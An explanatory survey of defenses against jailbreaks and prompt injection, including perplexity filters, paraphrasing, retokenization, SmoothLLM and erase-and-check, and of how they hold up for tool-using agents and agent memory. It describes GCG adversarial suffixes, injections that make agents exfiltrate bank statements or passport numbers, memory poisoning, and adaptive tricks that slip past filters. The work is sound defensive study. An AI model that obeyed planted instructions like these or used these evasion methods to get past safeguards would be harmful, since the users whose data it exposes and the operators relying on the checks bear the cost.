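# Misuse defenses built for single-turn chat, and how they fared with agents and reasoning models

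## How chat defenses were tested, and how agents and reasoning models differ

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Companies that offer them as chatbots train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud, and add software that screens inputs and outputs. Some users try to get around both the training and the screening. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this misuse enablement, in which an attacker deliberately circumvents a system owner's technical restrictions on its use, such as those against output that could harm other people.

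Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers proposed many defenses against misuse and tested most of them on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Models now also run programs, browse the web and work through long tasks. Whether the old defenses still help depends largely on the assumptions behind those tests.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the adversary, gives a model to make it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, the adversary is a third party who plants instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or search result. This can work because, as NIST explains, language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent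 to deal with the night's email, and one message contains text that leads the agent to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker.

The distinction matters for defenses because it determines where the suspicious text is. A filter on the user's message can catch a jailbreak, but not the attack in the email example, where the user is the victim and their message is harmless.

Writers do not consistently distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition of NIST's guide, objected that the agency had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" but still uses "direct prompt injection" for some things that users do themselves. The two categories also overlap, because a planted instruction can make an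 agent do something its safety rules forbid. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreaks of agents, count an injection as a jailbreak only in that case, not when it merely diverts a permitted task.

### The single-turn test

The test begins with a list of harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known list, AdvBench, to measure the attack it proposed. The main part of AdvBench is 500 instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous or illegal advice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and found that they reused AdvBench more than any other dataset.

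The tester turns each request into a prompt, either by sending it as it stands or by applying some attack to it, and collects one reply. A judge then labels the reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, write the attacker's task as the search for a prompt $P$ such that

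$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $G$ is the harmful goal and $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the model's reply. *HarmBench* (2024), another benchmark, has the same three stages: test cases, completions, and a classifier that scores them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge labels as successes. The formula has no place for a second message, a tool or an action.

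The measured attack success rate depends heavily on which judge scores the replies. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. A search for stock phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, agreed 90.7% of the time when given a suitable prompt. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges over the same 520 replies from one small Llama model. One judge put the attack success rate at 1.9%, another at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The highest figure came from OpenAI's moderation filter, which had flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. So when two papers report success rates a few points apart, the difference may come from the judges rather than the defenses.

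A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, which is why a fair test needs a second number. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. In the notation of *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026),

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D(x),$$

where $X$ is a set of harmless requests and $D(x)$ is 1 if the reply to $x$ counts as a refusal and 0 if it does not. (The detector in that paper compares only the opening of a reply with standard refusals, so a reply that starts with an apology and then helps anyway still counts against the model.)

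The refusal rate on harmless requests is only informative if those requests look a little dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defense that reacts to keywords will tend to block both. Chao and colleagues admit that some of the pairs are borderline, and model providers could reasonably disagree about whether to answer them.

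### Adversarial suffixes

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play scenarios and elaborate pretexts that took ingenuity and often stopped working. In 2023, Zou and colleagues automated the process with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string after it, called an adversarial suffix, which usually reads as gibberish. The search runs on an open model whose internals the attacker can inspect. Over several hundred rounds, it changes tokens in the suffix and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that begins this way tends to comply with the request.

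The same suffix could work for many requests, and suffixes found using small open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could only query. On 388 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% when the request came alone and 47.4% when it came with one suffix. The figure rose to 86.6% when Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked, which shows how much an attack success rate depends on the number of tries. Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% under the same test.

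GCG was convenient for testing defenses because its code was public, it required no skill at writing pretexts, and it produced a numerical result for any model. In the same year, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used it to test several defenses, with requests from AdvBench. GCG became the usual attack in defense papers, though researchers later disputed how much testing against suffix attacks proves.

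### The families of defense

Most defenses from this period are added around a model without changing it. The simplest block prompts that look statistically odd, for example because they have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Others rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, by paraphrasing it, splitting its words into different tokens or changing characters at random. Prompt classifiers are separate models that label requests as safe or unsafe. Reminders repeat the developer's rules next to the user's text or put markers around that text so that the model treats it with caution. Output checks withhold a harmful reply after the model has written it.

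NIST lists versions of all of these among the measures a provider can take once a model is in use, along with logging what users do and banning those who appear malicious. Training the model on examples of attacks differs because it changes the model itself.

### One agent run

An agent is a model that plans, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness, which is the program around the model, puts this request at the end of a prompt, after a system message, general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's permissions and the folder it is working in.

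The model first outputs some reasoning about what to do and a tool call, which is structured output that makes software act. Here the tool call is a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then use the contents to choose the next step, perhaps an edit, which the harness also runs. Codex also gives the model a tool for keeping a written plan up to date. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, such as "I added a diagram", and control returns to the user.

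A single request to an agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds to the prompt. Once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there. Some agents also keep memory between sessions. Mia and colleagues describe attacks that plant something in this memory during one conversation so that it takes effect in a later one. The full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

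Bolin notes that the main product of such a run is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine. The closing message only describes that work. The outcome also depends on more than the model. Anthropic describes an agent as four layers (model, harness, tools and environment) and warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

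Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering or acting, add another body of text. In a chat, this reasoning comes between the prompt and the reply, and a judge that scores only the reply does not check it. In an agent, the harness also puts the reasoning into the prompt for the next step, along with the tool call and the result. Access to the reasoning can be partial. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a readable summary of it plus an encrypted part that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An outside company that builds its own safety check around such a model could read only the summary.

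### Five assumptions

The single-turn test was a reasonable fit for the chatbots of 2023. It rests on five assumptions that follow from how the test works, whether or not a paper states them.

1. The harmful intent is visible in one user message. Each AdvBench instruction is complete in itself, and GCG leaves it standing in plain words in front of the suffix. A classifier that reads this one message has, in principle, everything it needs.

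2. The input is prose whose exact wording can change. Rewriting defenses depend on this. Jain and colleagues reasoned that a good paraphrase would keep the sense of an ordinary instruction and lose the precise sequence of tokens on which a suffix relies. For a question about history the user gives up very little. The prompts in an agent's loop also contain commands, file names and code.

3. One check per exchange is affordable. Some defenses are expensive even in chat: a method that sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt and pools the replies pays for several model queries each time. In an agent, Mia and colleagues point out, such costs can recur at planning, at tool use, at verification and in messages between agents. A check that takes one second adds one second to a chat reply. Run before every tool call, it adds five minutes to a run of 300 calls.

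4. The harm lies in the final text. The judge gets the reply and nothing else. That is sensible if the danger is a set of written instructions, and Chao and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a model can fulfill in text alone. Mia and colleagues draw a line between a jailbreak of the final response and unsafe behavior in a component of the agent, such as its planning, memory or tool use, which can occur even when the last message is harmless.

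5. The attack is fixed before the defense is chosen. In the simplest version of the test, a researcher computes suffixes against an undefended model, switches the defense on and counts how many still work. A real attacker may study the defense first and build an adaptive attack, one that takes the defense into account. Chao and colleagues warn that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Jain and colleagues did try attacks tailored to their defenses, but they regarded robustness against an attacker who knows every part of the system as an aspiration. Their more realistic attacker cannot see the model's parameters or the filters around it, much like an ordinary user of ChatGPT.

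## Perplexity filters

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, so a language model assigns them a very low probability. Soon after the attack appeared, two groups independently tested filters that block any prompt whose perplexity is too high, regardless of what it asks for.

### Computing the score

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition of perplexity:

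$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right].$$

The negative logarithm of a token's probability is small for an expected token and large for a surprising one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of these values over the text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

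Short texts can have high perplexity for trivial reasons, such as a typo. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045.

A plain filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. A windowed filter splits the prompt into short stretches and blocks the prompt if the perplexity of any stretch exceeds the threshold.

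Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, and the windowed filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in those requests. Every plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench therefore passes. This makes sense if the model's own training handles plain requests and the filter only has to stop the suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas instead searched for the threshold that best separated attacks from ordinary prompts, counting a missed attack as worse than a false alarm, and arrived at 997 with GPT-2. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the threshold by limiting the false-alarm rate to 5%.

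### Results on chat prompts

Jain and colleagues tested the filters against ordinary GCG suffixes with five small open models. At most 1% of the attacks got past the plain filter, and none got past the windowed one.

The problem with perplexity filters was that they also flagged harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model computed the probabilities. Jain and colleagues judged that dropping about one harmless request in ten would be untenable.

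In an adaptive attack, GCG searched for suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A larger weight made the suffixes useless as attacks. At the same small weight, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20-token and 34% for 5-token suffixes. The 10-token suffixes also passed a 10-token window more often than the other lengths did. Ten tokens was still the best window length on average, though defenders can't control the length of the suffix.

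Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's success to the weakness of the search methods of the time, and warned that those methods could improve quickly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that many newer attacks require fluent text, and that the filters have made low perplexity a practical constraint on attacks. The paper also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a developer who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

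Alon and Kamfonas compared 1,407 GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, such as single words from the middle of a conversation, and prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English often scored high too. Suffix attacks are fairly long because they include a full request plus the suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 working-style suffix attacks in their test set, but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. They had expected this, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six input defenses, notes that they had limited their method to statistically unusual strings.

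### One suffix in a long tool result

The chat tests used short prompts, in which the suffix made up much of the text. An agent may read a web page or log file thousands of tokens long. Suppose that ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3 (a perplexity of about 20) and that a 20-token suffix averages 8 (about 2,980). In a text of $n$ tokens that contains the suffix, the average is

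$$\frac{3(n-20) + 8 \cdot 20}{n} = 3 + \frac{100}{n}.$$

For a 40-token prompt this gives 5.5, or a perplexity of about 245. The perplexity falls to about 33 for a 200-token prompt and about 20.2 for a 20,000-token tool result, compared with 20.1 for the same result without the suffix. Two harmless web pages will differ in perplexity by far more than 0.1, so no threshold on the whole text can find the suffix.

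A windowed filter does not have this problem. A 20-token window that covers the suffix has a perplexity of about 2,980 however long the rest of the text is. But if the filter cuts the text into fixed blocks of 20 tokens, the suffix may fall half in one block and half in the next, and each block then has a perplexity of only 245. Blocks of 10 avoid this, because a 20-token suffix always covers at least one of them completely.

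But the windowed filter is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer text. Suppose one harmless 10-token block in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. A 200-token prompt has 20 blocks and a 0.2% chance of triggering a false alarm. A 20,000-token tool result has 2,000 blocks and an 18% chance. An agent that reads ten such results has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

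### Harmless text that is improbable

One block in 10,000 is probably optimistic for the material that agents handle. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, labels each change with an identifier of 40 hexadecimal digits that are effectively random. If a token covers three of these digits, it has $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible values, all about equally likely. No language model can predict a new identifier better than chance, so the identifier's perplexity is about 4,096, which is higher than that of the suffix in the example. The identifier is also about 13 tokens long, enough to fill a 10-token window, so a threshold that catches the suffix will block it too. Encryption keys and compressed or encoded data cause the same problem. Ordinary program code is probably less of a problem for recent models than it was for GPT-2, because they have trained on a great deal of it.

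Google DeepMind tested the filter on text that a tool-using model retrieves. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models tools for reading email and calendar entries. They planted prompt injections in that material, instructing the model to send private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The filter scored the retrieved text, not the user's message. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on harmless emails, it caught 75% of gibberish-type injections against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the injections from two other attack methods, which produce readable English.

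Even the 69–75% overstates the protection, because an attacker who can generate many strings needs only one that passes. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues used the most successful injection from each method, without adapting any to the filter. With the filter on, the best gibberish injection still worked in 98% of cases, and the best readable ones worked in 65% and 99.8%.

The 1% false-alarm rate comes from emails, which are mostly prose. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics could raise it. A window of 20 tokens worked best on their data, but they caution that there may be no single threshold and window size that suit all topics. They also note that the filter can add almost no computation, since a model already calculates these probabilities when it processes the text.

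### Agent memory

Several papers from 2026 tested whether a perplexity filter could keep an attacker's false notes out of the memory that some agents carry between sessions.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,227 cases and reports results for ten models. In a typical case, the attacker's note is a plain sentence saying that a company's software has moved to a new address, which the attacker controls. The paper measures how often the agent completed its tasks correctly with untampered memory, and how often a poisoned memory led it to do what the attacker wanted.

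| Defense on new memory entries | Correct on clean tasks | Followed the poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 58.6% |
| Perplexity combined with other signals | 93.2% | 30.5% |
| Consistency check against trusted entries | 93.7% | 20.1% |
| Language model as judge | 93.8% | 17.8% |

The plain filter reduced the agents' accuracy by a third and stopped almost none of the attacks. Gao and colleagues explain that it can remove useful technical records, such as web addresses, machine names, code and configuration values, while the poisoned notes are often fluent. In the simplest attacks, which consist of a single false record, agents followed the poisoned memory more often with the filter (50.5%) than without it (45.4%). Perhaps the filter had deleted true records that would have contradicted the false one. Gao and colleagues included the plain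 filter as a diagnostic, not as a practical defense.

The combined version adds two measures of how much an entry differs from what is already in memory, and it adjusts for the channel the entry came through. It did much better, but the consistency check, which doesn't use perplexity, did better still. That check compares each new entry with trusted ones and rejects entries that, for example, replace a known address with a different one.

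Stricter thresholds can make attacks less successful, but they can also make the agent less accurate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a different paper with the same name, scored memory entries with GPT-2 and lowered the perplexity threshold from 200 to 75. The success rate of a crude attack that strings its parts together fell from 59% to zero. The success rate of the paper's own attack, in which the false note is a natural sentence, fell from 88% to 40%. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 86% to 71%.

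The threshold can also be set relative to the other entries. The filter in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) first discards any entry with a perplexity above 10,000, then compares the rest with the median of their batch, allowing a deviation of up to the batch's median absolute deviation. By definition, about half of any batch lies at least that far above or below the median, so this limit will tend to remove many harmless entries. The filter also scores only the first 100 tokens of each entry.

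Relative thresholds are also weak in large collections, which contain many odd but genuine documents. *Someone Hid It* (2026) examined documents that an attacker had altered to manipulate a search system, in collections of around 50,000 documents each. The alterations raised perplexity, but no altered document scored higher than the highest-perplexity original. Most ranked outside the top 100, so a filter that removed the 100 highest-scoring documents would miss most of them.

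*MemMorph* (2026) found that a perplexity filter had little to detect in fluent poisoned records. Checking the meaning of entries helps more. A separate language model that looked for suspicious entries lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked more than half the time.

### Perplexity as one signal among several

Jain and colleagues had already suggested a better use for the filter in 2023. Instead of discarding a flagged prompt, a provider could pass it to another defense, such as paraphrasing, or use it as a clue in identifying malicious users. A false alarm then costs one extra check, and the user still gets an answer. Take the earlier example of a one-second check before each of 300 tool calls, which adds five minutes to a run. If the check runs only on the 8.9% of inputs that the windowed filter flags, it adds about 27 seconds. (The share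 would be higher for an agent that handles a lot of code and identifiers.)

Classifier cascades save computation in the same way, but their first stage must miss little, because text that passes it never reaches the second. A perplexity filter used as the first stage would let every fluent injection through. It is safer as one of several signals, as in the combined defense that Gao and colleagues tested. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* applies perplexity to individual tokens, which could let a defender examine or remove unusual passages and keep the rest.

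Perplexity remains useful when the scoring model has been trained on normal data from the system it monitors. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses it to find traces of intruders in computer logs. It trains a language model on normal logs and scores each new entry given the earlier ones, so the formula becomes $\text{PPL}(x \mid c)$, where $c$ is the preceding context. A line full of symbols that would get a high score from a general-purpose model can then get a low one if the system produces such lines every day. The method assumes that an attack changes the vocabulary, syntax or order of the entries. Developers could score an agent's record of tool calls in the same way, but misuse through ordinary commands might leave a record that looks normal.

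## Paraphrasing, retokenization and random perturbation of inputs

A perplexity filter has to recognize an adversarial suffix to stop it, but in 2023 researchers also tested defenses that change every prompt. These defenses rely on GCG's search producing one exact sequence of tokens, which usually stops working if a few characters change. Ordinary requests tolerate far more damage, and someone who asks for a "recipie for lentl soup" will still get a recipe. If the changes break the suffix but leave the request readable, the model receives a harmful request in more or less plain words and will probably refuse it.

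### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt and gave only the paraphrase to the model under attack. GCG's success rate against Vicuna, a small open chat model, fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate at which Vicuna complied with the requests without GCG's suffix. Against Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without a suffix. Alpaca complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix, so removing the suffix could not help much. GCG's success rate against Alpaca still fell from 96% to 88%, because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and Alpaca received the refusal instead.

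The quality of replies to harmless instructions dropped by 10–15%. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and replied by thanking the user for the information.

An attacker who has a copy of the paraphrasing model can also attack it directly. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a string that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a chosen ten-token attack string exactly. They thought the attack would be harder if the paraphraser's parameters and instructions were secret.

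Paraphrasing also doesn't always delete the suffix. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. The suffix disappeared in only 17. In the other 83, Vicuna turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to reply in Korean or to write the plan as a software test. Both are also common tricks in readable jailbreaks. The suffixes evidently carry some meaning that a paraphrase can preserve, although the paraphrased versions mostly failed as attacks. In a separate test, paraphrasing cut GCG's success against Vicuna from 100% to 20%.

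### Retokenization

Many language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges pairs that often occur together. "Studying" might end up as one token. BPE-dropout skips some of the merges at random, so the model might receive "study" and "ing" instead. This changes the token sequence that GCG found without changing the characters.

In Jain and colleagues' tests, using dropout to skip 40% of token merges cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on Falcon. Dropout also slightly weakened the models' refusals. Vicuna complied with 6% of plain harmful requests under normal tokenization and 11% under dropout, probably because its safety training had covered only normally tokenized text. Jain and colleagues suggested using dropout during training as well, so that a model learns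 to refuse requests tokenized either way.

### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could push its success rate below 1%. A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix or where it starts, so SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt. It makes $N$ copies and changes a random share of the characters in each, for example by replacing them. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each reply as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random reply from the majority group.

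Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and random replacement, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies cut the rate on Vicuna to about 14%. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks for another. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it much more on GPT-3.5.

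Changing characters also worsens responses to harmless prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When more characters were changed, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and several commonly used judges count such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

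### What the vote adds

Suppose that each perturbed copy defeats a particular attack with probability 0.8, independently of the other copies. If $X$ of ten copies defeat it, the probability that a majority do is

$$P(X \geq 6) = \sum_{t=6}^{10} \binom{10}{t}\, 0.8^{t}\, 0.2^{10-t} \approx 0.967.$$

SmoothLLM itself would reach about 0.994, because it returns a harmless reply when the copies split five to five.

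The majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If each copy has a 0.4 probability of defeating the attack, as may happen with a readable jailbreak, the vote defeats it with a probability of only about 0.17.

The independence assumption holds for any one prompt, because SmoothLLM draws the changes for each copy separately. But 0.8 then has to be the probability for that prompt, not an average across attacks. If perturbation always defeated four attacks out of five and never defeated the fifth, the average would still be 0.8, but a vote would stop only 80% of attacks, however many copies it used. Robey and colleagues' formal guarantee also assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix change. That is a fair approximation for GCG, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for fluent text.

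Running ten copies of a prompt takes ten model calls instead of one, plus the judging. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find a suffix, so the attacker still does far more work. However, an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the defender has to run the copies for every prompt, including harmless ones. An agent that makes 300 model calls in a run would make 3,000 with ten copies of each. Running the copies in parallel would save time but wouldn't reduce the computation.

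### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defense with a guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented. It runs a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the full prompt and then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

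In the proof, $P$ is a harmful request that the filter recognizes, and the attacker sends $P + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions omits exactly $\alpha$, leaving $P$, which the filter flags. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts with such suffixes as the filter alone catches without them. On AdvBench, this guaranteed minimum was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

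The certificate doesn't help with requests that the filter misses even without added tokens, or with an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. Checking also takes a lot of computation if the added tokens can be anywhere. For one block of up to $d$ tokens in a text of $n$ tokens, the number of versions to check is about $nd$, which is 400,000 for a 20,000-token tool result and a 20-token block. If the added tokens can be scattered, the number grows roughly as $n^d$. Checking short prompts for six scattered tokens took the small classifier 28 seconds per prompt.

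Faster variants lack the guarantee. One variant checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, and it caught over 90% of GCG suffixes in under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### Semantic smoothing

SemanticSmooth, by Ji and colleagues, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its random typos with seven kinds of rewrites that preserve meaning: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network picks the rewrites for each prompt. It tends to correct the spelling of harmless prompts, which changes little, and to summarize suspicious ones, which can remove the fictional story around a harmful request.

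The comparison of defenses used Vicuna, with attacks prepared against the undefended model. The last column gives the share of explicit requirements in the harmless prompts, such as "use only lower case", that the replies met.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 29.8% |
| SmoothLLM (replacement) | 0% | 46% | 18.7% |
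| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 22.9% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2% | 20% | 44.2% |

SmoothLLM more than halved Vicuna's ability to follow detailed instructions, a much bigger loss than on the reasoning test. Erase-and-check also did badly, which Ji and colleagues attributed to false alarms. Kumar and colleagues had measured false alarms on harmless prompts that ChatGPT wrote for them. SemanticSmooth had a small advantage because Ji and colleagues trained its network on other prompts from the same instruction set and the same two attacks. PAIR succeeded 34% of the time when they ran it directly against the defended model.

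*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) retested the summarizing version, with much less encouraging results. It used jailbreaks that encode the request against two models that accept images as well as text. The attacks still succeeded 81% of the time on one model and 83% on the other, where the rate without the defense was 94%.

### Text that has to stay exact

All these methods except erase-and-check replace the text the model reads. This is tolerable for prose, which is redundant enough that a reader can work out what a misspelled word should have been. Much of what an agent reads and writes lacks this redundancy.

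Take the file path `/home/ana/projects/billing/src/parser.py`, which is 40 characters long. If each character changes with probability 0.1, the path survives intact with probability $0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$. Among ten perturbed copies, the chance that even one contains the correct path is about 14%, so a majority vote has almost no chance of recovering it. The same calculation gives these survival rates for other kinds of text:

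| Text | Length in characters | Intact at 5% change | Intact at 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON key `customer_id` | 11 | 57% | 31% |
| File path | 40 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Git identifier (a hash) | 40 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Web address | 60 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Quoted sentence | 120 | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

Programs use JSON to exchange data as pairs of keys and values. A program that expects `customer_id` will reject or ignore `custamer_id`. A capable model may correctly guess a common key or parts of the path, but it cannot guess a hash. An altered web address may also belong to someone else.

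Errors in quoted evidence are harder to notice. An agent might have to quote a contract clause that sets a penalty of $1,450. A model can reconstruct a fluent sentence from a garbled copy, but if the figure has become $1,950, the agent can't tell from the sentence that it changed. Even an accurate paraphrase prevents the agent from quoting the original wording.

Unlike the other rewriting methods, retokenization with BPE-dropout leaves every character in place, so a file path stays intact, though the model may copy it less reliably from unfamiliar tokens. However, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes retokenization as dropping random tokens from the data, which could remove a folder from the path.

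### Rewriting what an agent retrieves

To defend an agent against prompt injections, a paraphraser rewrites the text that the agent retrieves. It may leave out a detail that the task needs, because it has no information about the task. It may also preserve a planted instruction, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning, and an instruction such as "Send the passport number to this address" is just as dangerous when reworded.

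*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* tested paraphrasing with GPT-4 on seven language tasks. Paraphrasing the data cut the average score on the attacker's task from 0.75 to 0.21. It also lowered the average score on the user's task by 0.14 when no attack was present. Sentiment analysis fell only from 0.96 to 0.93, but hate-speech detection fell from 0.79 to 0.50, perhaps because the paraphraser softened the abusive wording. Grammar correction fell from 0.48 to 0.01 because the paraphraser replaced the sentence the user wanted corrected.

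Paraphrasing sometimes discards the entire input. When *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applied the same defense using GPT-4o and the recommended instruction, the model consistently returned one unrelated sentence: "You have been trained on information available until October 2023." In an automated pipeline, the agent would have received that sentence in place of the contents of its email or file. A more explicit instruction fixed the problem.

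Shi and colleagues also tested paraphrasing on Gemini 2.0, where it cut the success rate of the best gibberish injection from 98.6% to 17.6%. The best readable injection still worked 77% of the time, and 95% when the attack search ran against the defended model.

Random changes can even help an attacker whose injection is in plain language. Shi and colleagues took an injection that worked in 4% of held-out cases and repeatedly removed random vowels and changed the capitalization of random letters, keeping the most successful version. After 100 rounds, it worked in 32%.

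The loss of data was harder to see in Shi and colleagues' experiments. On an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing 1,000 harmless spam emails did not make the agent's summaries worse. But summarizing a spam email requires little detail, and they warn that paraphrasing could do more harm to complicated text. They also note that the paraphrase has to finish before the main model can start, whereas many classifiers can run alongside it.

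Agents with long-term memory already rewrite text routinely, often condensing a conversation before storing it. Wang and colleagues designed their memory attack to survive this step by making its trigger resemble a name, since models tend to copy names word for word.

For code, there is more evidence on how paraphrasing affects attacks than on how it affects usefulness. *CodeAttack* (2024) presents harmful requests as code-completion tasks. Paraphrasing left the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 unchanged at 84%, and the largest drop on any of five models was from 86% to 74%. None of these experiments had an agent edit files or run programs after the paraphrasing, so they don't measure how many coding tasks would fail. Mia and colleagues ran chat defenses inside an agent and found that the benefits depended heavily on the model and the attack, and that the defenses could add substantial refusals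 and delay.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to perturb only the prose and leave code, paths, keys and web addresses unchanged. This would preserve most of the text that must stay exact, but attackers could put a suffix or an instruction in the unchanged parts, such as code comments and long web addresses. The defense would also have to distinguish JSON values that contain prose, such as a paragraph from a customer, from those that must stay exact, such as an account number.

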